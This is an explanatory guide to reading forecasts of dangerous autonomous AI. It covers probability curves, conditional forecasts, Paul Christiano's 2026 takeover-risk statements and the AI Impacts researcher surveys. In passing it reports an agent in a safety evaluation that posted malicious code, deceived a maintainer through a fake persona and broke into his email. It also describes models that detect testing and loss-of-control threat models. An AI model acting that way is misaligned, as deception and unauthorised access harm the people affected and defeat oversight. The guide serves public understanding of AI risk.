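# When will dangerous autonomous AI arrive? How to read and check expert forecasts and early warnings

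## What a forecast of dangerous AI states

AI timeline forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or cause a given kind of harm. Many forecasts concern autonomous AI, meaning systems that carry out long pieces of work without a person directing each step, and the fear that such systems could escape human control. This fear is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, notes that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both voiced it. Forecasters now estimate how likely this loss of control is and when it might happen, and their dates differ widely.

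The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on a standing panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050. That November, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as the journalist Paul Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026). These forecasts are decades apart, but they may be about different events. The panel was forecasting when companies would sell an AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at desk work for an affordable price. Christiano was describing a world in which AI systems run things and nobody can stop them. Companies could sell the panel's AI system for years without a takeover.

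The two statements may also refer to different probabilities. The panel gave even odds by 2050, while a "high risk" can be well below even odds. To compare them, a reader needs to know the probabilities that a single date summarizes.

### The curve behind a date

A forecast of when something will happen can be drawn as a curve whose height at each year is the probability that the event will have happened by then. Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution function. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. It may never reach 100%, because the event may never happen.

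Here is an invented curve, for an invented forecaster writing at the end of 2026:

| By the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it has happened | 4% | 10% | 20% | 29% | 50% | 60% | 72% | 85% |

Her median forecast is 2035, the date by which she gives the event a 50% chance. Her 10% point is 2028. Her modal forecast, the single most likely year, is 2029, because the curve rises by ten points in that year and by less in any other. She still thinks there is a 90% chance that the event will not happen in 2029. From the same forecast, she could tell reporters that the most likely year is 2029, that the event has even odds of happening by 2035, or that there is a one-in-five chance of it within three years.

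The mode usually comes before the median in AI forecasts because the uncertainty is lopsided. An event that has not happened yet can come only a little sooner than expected, but it can slip by generations. A forecast from December 2025 has this shape. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave the full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. Five years separate his first two points, and more than fifty separate the last two. (He has since moved his dates earlier.)

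A wide curve also lets people quote the same source for opposite purposes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) puts the chance that unaided machines outperform humans at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Someone could accurately quote the 2027 figure to alarm readers or the 2047 figure to reassure them.

Then there are conditions. A conditional forecast is a probability that holds only if something else is true. Suppose the invented forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that governments or companies deliberately slow AI down. If they do, she gives the event 5% by the end of 2030. If they don't, she gives it 45%. Her overall figure weighs the two cases:

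0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 5% = 29%

That is the number in the table. Her 45% applies only if nobody slows down, and quoting it without that condition raises her forecast by more than half.

Real forecasts carry such conditions more often than their headlines suggest. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November 2026 that AI would probably overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The panel's 2050 is the median date if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The 2047 figure comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which required respondents to assume that human science continues without major disruption, so their estimates exclude events such as a war over Taiwan's chip factories.

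### The events people forecast

Readers can't interpret a forecast curve without knowing which event it describes. The table lists events roughly from the narrowest to the most drastic.

| Event | Defining test | Whose test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather keep the AI than all its human software engineers. Working alone, the AI is as productive as those engineers would be without AI. | AI Futures Project |
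| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose its AI researchers over a team of the best human researchers in the world working without AI. | Lifland and colleagues |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | No agreed test. In one version, a commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. | Forecasting Research Institute |
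| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. | AI Impacts |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | For any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. | AI Impacts |
| Superintelligence | At virtually all mental tasks, the AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. | AI Futures Project |
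| AI takeover | AI systems pursue goals of their own and call the shots, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. | Christiano, in Wells |

AGI has the least settled meaning of these terms. The AI Futures Project has mostly abandoned the word for narrower terms, such as "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI precisely, but someone must still judge when a system meets the definition, so it asks for the year in which most of its own panelists will agree that AGI exists. Readers can't check a headline's date for AGI if it gives no test for whether AGI has arrived.

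Researchers date FAOL decades later than HLMI, although the two seem to describe the same event. HLMI includes physical work, so a machine that can write a legal brief but cannot fix a roof does not qualify. Both tests concern what is possible. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive while most people still have their jobs.

AI does not have to reach these milestones in the order of the rows. An AI company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher long before robots can do a plumber's job competently. Superintelligence, as the AI Futures Project defines it, covers only mental tasks, so it too could come before HLMI.

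Forecasters disagree about how much time separates the rows. AI Impacts asked researchers how soon after HLMI there would be machines vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty. Lifland starts from a much less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder, and in the December 2025 forecast he gave a 60% chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of it. Someone who shares Lifland's view will therefore treat "full automation of coding" as an urgent warning, while someone who shares the median researcher's view may treat it as news about the software industry.

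### From a capability date to a catastrophe date

"Dangerous autonomous AI" is missing from the table because it has no single agreed test. The nearest official term is "loss of control", which official bodies define in different ways. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If a model dodged every shutdown command for a week until engineers cut the power, that would be loss of control under the European definition but not under the report's, because the engineers could still regain control by cutting the power.

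*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) widens the term in another way, by including cases where people passively cede control to AI as well as cases where AI systems actively undermine the controls. The definition would cover a government that let software make more and more of its decisions until it could no longer take back control, even if the software never undermined any controls.

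For the active kind, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that must all be met. The AI must be able to hide what it is doing, carry out long plans and defeat attempts to regain control, though experts disagree on what level of these abilities would be enough. It must also have the freedom to act. A customer-service chatbot can do little harm, but the same model with a cloud-computing account could in principle start copies of itself. Finally, it must be disposed to use its abilities against people's wishes, either because someone instructs it to or because it learned the wrong goal in training. In one small experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot.

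Even if an AI has bad goals and real power, safeguards would also have to fail for it to succeed. People may notice the problem and shut the AI down, recall the product or pass a law. A forecast of when AI will have the necessary capabilities therefore covers only one of the conditions for that outcome.

The arithmetic is short. Take the invented curve again and let it stand for AI capable of a takeover, with its 50% chance by 2035. Suppose the forecaster also thinks that, if such AI exists by 2035, there is a 20% chance that it has taken over by then. Her probability of a takeover by 2035 is

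50% × 20% = 10%

She gives the capability a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, but the catastrophe only a 10% chance by then. If she always puts the chance that the capability leads to catastrophe at 20%, her forecast for the catastrophe will never reach 50%. Even by 2100, when her curve for the capability reaches 85%, the chance of catastrophe is only 17%. A second forecaster could accept her whole curve but use 80% instead of 20%. He would put the chance of catastrophe at 40% by 2035, and it would pass 50% in the early 2040s. The two forecasters agree about AI progress but disagree about what happens once the AI exists, so evidence about the speed of progress won't settle the matter.

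The 2047 date in the AI Impacts survey is a forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a capability, though some people cite it as the year when researchers expect dangerous AI. The survey asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment in separate questions, and respondents did not name a year for either. Two of the three wordings gave no time limit. The third asked about the next hundred years and drew a median answer of 5%.

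The best-known worked example of such multiplication is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He gave 65% to it becoming possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it. He gave 80% to strong incentives to build such systems, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive. He gave 65% to some of these systems seeking power and doing more than a trillion dollars of damage, 40% to that damage growing into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and 95% to this being an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these figures give about a 5% chance of catastrophe, far below the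 65% chance of the capability alone.

Carlsmith had limited confidence in the 5%. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have come true, so they may set the later probabilities too low. They also avoid very high probabilities, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the product. A catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps, so the product is a lower limit. But estimating the final probability directly can hide how many things have to go wrong. He tried a version with three steps and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to his own figures. Using low and high values for each step, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

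The first of those steps also shows that a catastrophe could happen before HLMI. The systems Carlsmith describes have to beat people only at things like hacking, persuasion, strategy and science. An AI might be good enough at those to be dangerous while still being bad at nursing or plumbing, so a late date for HLMI is weak evidence that dangerous AI is also far off.

Christiano himself keeps the two kinds of number apart. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked him about the coming year. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence at about one in three if developers do not slow down, and the chance of an AI takeover at nearer 10% than 1%. Dividing the second figure by the first, to get about 30%, would not show how likely he thinks superintelligence is to take over, because only the first figure assumes that developers do not slow down. He said that if they go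 full speed ahead without precautions that would slow them much, the risk of a takeover within the year is significantly more than 10%.

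## Working out what an early warning claims

Christiano's podcast figures were not the only ones he gave that autumn. Between September and November 2026 he described the danger in several numbers and a few adjectives. They covered different events and different periods, and only some came with conditions. An early-arrival warning is a public statement that dangerous AI has a serious chance of arriving within about three years. A reader who meets one should answer five questions before deciding whether to believe it:

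1. What does the speaker expect to happen?
2. By when? The clock starts on the day the person spoke, which may be months before the reader hears of it.
3. How likely does the speaker think it is? If the warning has only an adjective, the same person may have given a number elsewhere.
4. What has to be true for that probability to apply?
5. Is this the speaker's own belief, or are they passing on somebody else's?

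The event is the easiest of these to get wrong, because people use "AI timeline" to refer to many different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six: AI gaining a particular ability, AI having an effect in the physical world, AI taking over AI research without human involvement, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a takeover that everyone can see, and everyone's death. People could pass the point of no return without noticing, so two forecasters who expect the same events could still give different dates for "losing control".

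The answers should come from a transcript or the speaker's own writing where there is one. For Christiano there are both.

### What Christiano said

The September row in this table comes from Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). The lecture rows come from Wells, who quotes the opening lecture at length, and the podcast rows come from the transcript Patel published.

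| Where | Event | Deadline | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement, September 9 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | None ("all-things-considered") |
| Hinton Lectures, November 9 | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" | None |
| Hinton Lectures, November 9 | AI takeover | Three years | "Something like a coin flip" | AI development continues as rapidly as possible |
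| Hinton Lectures, November 9 | AI takeover | Six to 12 months | "Meaningful risk" | None |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, November 16 | AI takeover | One year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, November 16 | AI takeover | One year | "Significantly more than a 10% risk" | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them much |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, November 16 | Superintelligence | One year | About one in three | Developers do not slow down |

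The last row is about a capability, and the others are about people losing control. "Irreversible loss of control" and "takeover" may not mean exactly the same thing, which is one reason to compare the September and November figures only loosely.

His most quoted sentence is missing from the table because it has no deadline. He told the Toronto audience that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That claim covers the rest of their lives, which could be sixty years for a young listener. It also doesn't imply a probability above 50%, since an AI accident only has to be more likely than heart disease, cancer or any other single cause.

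The adjectives are less alarming than they sound, at least by his own usage. In the September statement he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term", and a footnote to that sentence gave the 4% and 15%. Two months later he told the lecture audience that there was "meaningful risk" within six to 12 months. He may have had a higher number in mind by then, but he had recently used the same phrase for a 4% risk. His time window also varied. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026) reports that at the second lecture he spoke of "material risk even within the next six to 18 months".

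The 10% is also less precise than it looks. Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude. On a ratio scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is a little above 3%, so his September figure of 4% would also be "more like" 10% than 1%. His estimate probably did rise in the autumn, since he told Patel that a hypothetical risk had become a "pretty severe" one, and that this had been on his mind especially in the last few weeks. But we can't tell from "more like" how far it rose. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, kept "about" in the headline and quoted the original sentence beneath it, which is the right way to report such a number.

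### The condition on the coin flip

The three-year figure also appears in EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), where it applies "if AI labs fail to take proactive steps". Christiano's condition in the lecture was instead that companies build AI as quickly as they can. The article does say several times that the figure is conditional, and it warns readers that the one-year and three-year numbers cover different periods.

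That changes which scenario the number applies to. "Failing to take proactive steps" sounds like companies carrying on as they are, so a reader would take 50% as the forecast for the world we live in. Building as quickly as possible is an extreme case, and Dellinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* that Christiano said companies like OpenAI are not going to do it. He therefore thinks the true risk is below 50%, though it is unclear how far below. Wells reports that he hopes governments will slow development sharply, but he also said that even with realistic policy responses "the risk remains exceptionally high". The 15% from September is the only three-year percentage in the table without a condition.

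A conditional forecast leaves open how likely its condition is, and readers can easily adopt someone else's estimate of that likelihood without noticing. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that the one-year risk is more than 10% without a significant slowdown, and that a slowdown seems unlikely. The number and the condition come from Christiano, but Mowshowitz added the judgment that a slowdown seems unlikely.

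Christiano was stating his own belief. Headlines called him an OpenAI board member, which he has been since September, but he told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the board's views. In his September statement, he mentions OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, but his own view is that it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Quoting the 18 months as Christiano's forecast would make him sound much more certain than he is.

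Wilkins (2026) made a worse mistake in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attributing someone else's forecast to Christiano. The forecast put the chance at "maybe 20 percent" that within a year AI leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote it in an online post. Wilkins links to Dellinger's article, which had attributed the words to Shlegeris four days earlier, so a reader could have caught the error by following the link.

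### Whether the numbers fit together

Can someone believe in a 10% risk over one year and a 50% risk over three? The arithmetic uses what statisticians call a hazard rate: the chance that something happens in a given year if it has not happened already. Suppose the hazard rate stays at 10%. The chance of getting through each year without a takeover is 90%, so the chance of a takeover within three years is

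1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27%

That is well short of 50%. If the first year stays at 10%, the hazard rate *h* in each of the two later years has to satisfy

0.9 × (1 − *h*)² = 0.5

which makes *h* about 25%. The risk would have to jump to two and a half times its first-year level and stay there.

A yearly risk that rises over time would fit Christiano's view. He told the lecture audience that "much of the risk is further out", and it makes sense that a takeover would be less likely in a year when superintelligence may not exist yet. His September figures also rise. A constant 4% a year gives 11.5% over three years, so reaching his 15% takes about 6% in each of the later two years, one and a half times the first year's risk. If his November estimate rose in the same proportion, 10% in the first year would become 15% in each of the next two, for a total of about 35%, a figure he has not given himself.

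The better explanation for the gap is that the two numbers have different conditions. The 10% includes the chance that companies slow down, while the coin flip applies only if they do not. The coin flip should therefore be compared with his other one-year figure from the podcast, "significantly more than a 10% risk" at full speed. A constant risk of about 21% a year gives 50% over three years, and 21% is significantly more than 10%. So his statements are consistent even if the risk at full speed does not rise.

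A reader can do this check with a quick, rough calculation. It guards against exaggeration in both directions, but it can't show that any of the numbers are right. It would be a mistake to multiply the 10% by three, or to assume that half of the 50% probability falls before the middle of 2028.

### Christiano's reasons

In the September statement, Christiano writes that the percentages express his subjective beliefs and do not come from a model. He supports them with an argument that starts with AI companies automating their own research. Once AI systems can do all of that research, any improvement in how companies train them also makes the automated researchers better or more numerous, and they then find the next improvement. This loop could stall because ideas get harder to find and experiments need scarce chips. Christiano thinks the evidence is "very uncertain" but suggests that the loop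 may be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He believes the result would be superintelligence.

He then argues that such a system might turn against people because of how companies train it. They use reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The agent may come to put the score, or something that went along with it, ahead of helping people. It would then have reason to hide what it did and to resist anyone who got in the way. He says recent incidents show this is more than theory. In Toronto he described one, which Field (2026) recounts in *‘Sock puppets’*. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security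 Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project to complete its task. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second persona, posing as a user of the product, to vouch for the code. It also broke into the maintainer's email. This is good evidence that a trained agent will deceive people to finish a job. But a software maintainer is a much easier opponent than a government, so we learn little from the incident about whether an AI could win.

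On that question he relies mostly on reasoning. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him saying that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, a person on the street might not know whether the problem was the AI itself or the government or a technology company abusing it. He also warned that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior, which makes a good test result less reassuring. He does not expect a technical fix to arrive in time by itself. According to Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

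He argues that companies can't rely on stopping when things look bad, because their security is too weak. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, a rival state could steal the model or the methods and carry on. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the work on algorithms. So he wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, while they fix their security, which he thinks would take months, possibly a year. According to Constantin, he admits that few people share this view.

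Most of that argument would have made sense years ago, but the speed of progress in the autumn of 2026 made it urgent for him. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and to an estimate by the testing organization METR that AI progress had sped up. In the second lecture, Scott reports, he said the advances in mathematics in October surpassed those of the previous decade and called them "an extremely alarming warning shot". He raised the possibility that the same thing could happen in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also gets more money and attention because the companies badly want to automate it. He sees "really no evidence" that progress will slow in the next four years.

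The date in Christiano's warning depends mainly on when AI can do all of AI research. By his September estimate, that could take several years. If it takes four, his three-year deadline will probably pass without a takeover, even if he is right about everything else. His arguments about training, deception and security would still hold, and the danger would remain. Someone can therefore agree with him that superintelligence would be hard to control and still doubt that it will arrive by November 2029. A reader who expects automated research next year, but thinks companies will learn to control the AI it produces, could accept his one in three and reject his 10%.

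### Other warnings from 2026

Several other people gave warnings in the same months, some much more specific than others. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few months before the Toronto lectures. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, summarizes his message as a warning that the race to build ever more powerful models is an existential threat to humanity. This roughly identifies an event but gives no date, probability or condition. Giving up a job at a leading AI company is some evidence of sincerity, but a warning without a date can't be proved wrong about timing and doesn't support any particular year.

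Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, gave no date there either, at least in Field's account. He said that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to ensure it stays under control. His estimate of when it will arrive has therefore moved earlier, but he could mean five years from now or twenty-five.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organization called Resolution, gave a time frame in an interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Tom Reed writes in a summary of the interview that Irving expects "full-blown superintelligence could arrive within two to three years". Irving was speaking on June 29, 2026, so the period runs from mid-2028 to mid-2029. Counting from November would make those dates nearly five months too late. The event he describes is a capability, and he thinks the AI companies' plans for keeping such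 systems safe might work, though he sees no compelling evidence that they would survive the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Someone who expects that something *could* happen might think it 60% likely or 10% likely, so Irving's date is not a median forecast.

Eli Lifland, whose forecasts for automated coding were discussed earlier, wrote that he felt "very worried" that people might lose control of their future within three to 12 months. Dellinger quotes this next to Christiano's figures. Lifland's deadline is precise and shorter than Christiano's three years, but he gives no probability. The event he describes is also closer to Mowshowitz's point of no return than to a visible takeover, so people may still argue about whether he was right if the year passes and life goes on as usual.

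Shlegeris's post answers the five questions almost completely. He gave a probability of maybe 20% and a deadline of one year, and he described an event that an ordinary person could check: AI that pursues the wrong goals prevents you from going about life normally. This event is much broader than Christiano's takeover because it includes collateral damage, such as the release of bioweapons or the start of major wars, which could happen while people still governed themselves. Shlegeris's 20% is twice Christiano's 10%, but the two may not disagree, because Shlegeris's figure includes every takeover that ruins daily life within the year as well as disasters that stop short of one.

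Sometimes two forecasters do answer the same question. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discuss how likely it is that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo said more than 50% and Erdil about 20%. The event and the deadline are the same, so the gap between the numbers is a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Their dates for other events suggest a larger disagreement. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and a headline could make this look like a thirteen-year gap. But Erdil still gives the early explosion a one-in-five chance, and both told Patel that the world needs a plan for it.

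## Reading the large surveys of AI researchers

Readers can compare Kokotajlo with Erdil because both answered the same question. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, makes such comparisons possible on a much larger scale. In its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), it asks people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will reach various milestones, using almost the same wording each time. The survey produced both the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the much less quoted date of 2116 for the full automation of labor (FAOL).

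AI Impacts calculates both years from thousands of partial answers, and possibly no respondent wrote down either one. It has to choose whom to invite, how to ask the questions, how to turn each person's answers into a curve, and how to combine the curves. Some of these choices barely affect the date, but others move it by decades.

### The surveys so far

AI Impacts and its collaborators ran the first survey in 2016, among people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Katja Grace, who led the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the resulting paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

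Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019 and published it in 2022. They reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI. Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot, so AI Impacts warns in its *2022 expert survey on progress in ai* that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own. The 2019 results therefore don't belong on a trend line with the other surveys.

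In 2022 AI Impacts returned to nearly the original wording and heard from 738 people. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2164. In October 2023 AI Impacts heard from 2,778 people. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the survey paper that the dates moved to 2047 for HLMI, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and 2116 for FAOL, 48 years earlier.

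Since the questions hardly changed, wording can't account for that shift. The obvious explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys. But AI Impacts also invited researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, and some of the 13 years could come from the newly included researchers.

The most recent survey dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published the report in September 2026. One of its forecasts already looks much too late. Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in the same month the report came out, although formal validation could take several years. By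 October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The report appeared 21 months after researchers gave their answers, so it may not show what they think now. The 2047 and 2116 dates are even older and come from answers given in October 2023. Anyone who quotes them in late 2026 should say so, and should check them against the 2024 report first.

### Who answers

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people. It tried to reach every author from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 15% took part. Large surveys of busy people rarely do much better. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

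The more serious worry is that the 15% who responded differ from the 85% who didn't. A commenter called lilly argued under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) that many AI researchers are not much concerned about risk, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who responded.

AI Impacts had taken several steps against this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received about $50 each. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page, so few people quit when they saw the questions about extinction. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as in the whole group.

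That last check is a good answer to the objection about risk, but it doesn't settle much about dates, since people can agree on a 5% risk and disagree by fifty years about when the machines will arrive. AI Impacts' evidence about dates comes from comparing demographic groups. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. The exceptions, by AI Impacts' count, included women, who took part at about 66% of the base rate, and researchers with more than 1,000 citations, at 69%. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia took part at 84%, and as a group they expected HLMI earlier than the others. If they had answered as often as everyone else, the headline date would have been somewhat earlier than 2047.

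Comparing the demographics of respondents and non-respondents helps only if opinions about AI correlate with demographics. Two researchers of the same age, sex and country can disagree completely about the future of AI, and non-respondents outnumber respondents by nearly six to one.

AI Impacts invites respondents because they have published AI research, which requires no skill at forecasting. Only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace writes that "there seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and that readers should treat them as rough estimates. She argues that they are still worth collecting because policymakers have to rely on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be in the room.

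### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three numbers about a milestone, rather than a full probability curve. Half of the respondents get fixed years and estimate how likely machines are to reach the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half get fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent answers in the same form throughout.

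In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the researcher Tom Adamczewski went back to the raw answers from 2023. These were the medians:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
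| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The two forms of the question produce different forecasts, though they should produce the same one. For HLMI, people who were given a probability and asked for a year put a 50% chance 20 years away, while people who were given years and asked for a probability put it 40 years away. Across the survey, fixed years always produced the later forecast. For the job of retail salesperson, the median answer in the fixed-years group was a 50% chance by 2043, which would have been later than about 85% of the answers in the other group.

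AI Impacts can't tell which form of the question better captures what people believe, so it pools the answers to both. Pooling them requires a full probability curve for each person, because one group never gave a probability for 2043 and the other never gave a year by which the probability would reach 50%.

Here is how the pooling works with only two people, each of whom gives the median answers for HLMI. The first has 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. The second has 10% by 2033, 30% by 2043 and 50% by 2063. For 2043, the average of their forecasts is

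(50% + 30%) ÷ 2 = 40%

If we join each person's points with straight lines and average them year by year, the combined curve reaches 50% in about 2052, a date neither person gave. AI Impacts does the same with all its respondents and gets 2047.

It uses a gamma distribution, a family of smooth, lopsided curves, instead of straight lines. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. A computer looks for the curve that comes closest to all three answers, but sometimes even the closest curve fits badly. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the likelihood at 99.98%, which reduces the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in five thousand.

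Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Part of the problem was that the fitting method treated a miss of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere, although going from 94% to 99% changes a forecast far more than going from 50% to 55%. He tried a measure that corrects for this, and separately tried more flexible curves that he designed to pass through all three points. Neither change moved the combined forecast much, so the poor fits give little reason to doubt the 2047 date. He says he doesn't fully understand why the forecast barely changed, though most of the original fits were acceptable and averaging may have diluted the effect of the bad ones.

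### Averaging people who disagree

The averaging method matters much more. The most natural method would be to take the mean of everyone's number of years until a 50% chance. For HLMI in 2023, that gives 1,310 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers and nobody can give a number below zero to balance them. The survey instead takes the mean of everyone's probability for each year on the chart.

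This avoids the absurd result, but a minority can still pull the average a long way. Among people who gave a probability for HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. At least 15% of them answered zero, and at least 15% answered 50% or more. The high answers raise the mean above the median because they can be much further from 10% than the low answers, which stop at zero.

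Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, because this gives more weight to very low and very high forecasts. In Adamczewski's example, one pair of forecasters says 1% and 10%, and another says 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary mean is about 5% for both pairs, even though the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. This method fails on the survey data, though, because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the whole average zero. But by Adamczewski's rough estimate, using the ordinary mean is like assuming that nobody answered below 10% or above 90%, which is strange for a survey that asks people for their 10% and 90% points.

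He used the median instead, so that the combined curve follows the respondent in the middle. He also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers, for reasons that come up below. This is what happened to the dates:

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

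(His recalculation of FAOL lands six years from the published 2116.)

Adamczewski is moderately confident about merging the two questions but has "very low" confidence that switching to the median is an improvement, so it would be a mistake to read the bottom row as the corrected answer. The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mainly from adding the FAOL answers, since the mean and the median give similar midpoints when he keeps the two questions separate. They differ more at the ends of the curve, where the median gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, which makes the researchers look more certain as a group.

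He is very confident in a simpler proposal, which is to show how much people disagree. In his combined data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Earlier charts from the survey partly hid this disagreement. They drew a narrow band around the average to show how precisely AI Impacts had measured it, but a casual reader could take the band for the range of opinion. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

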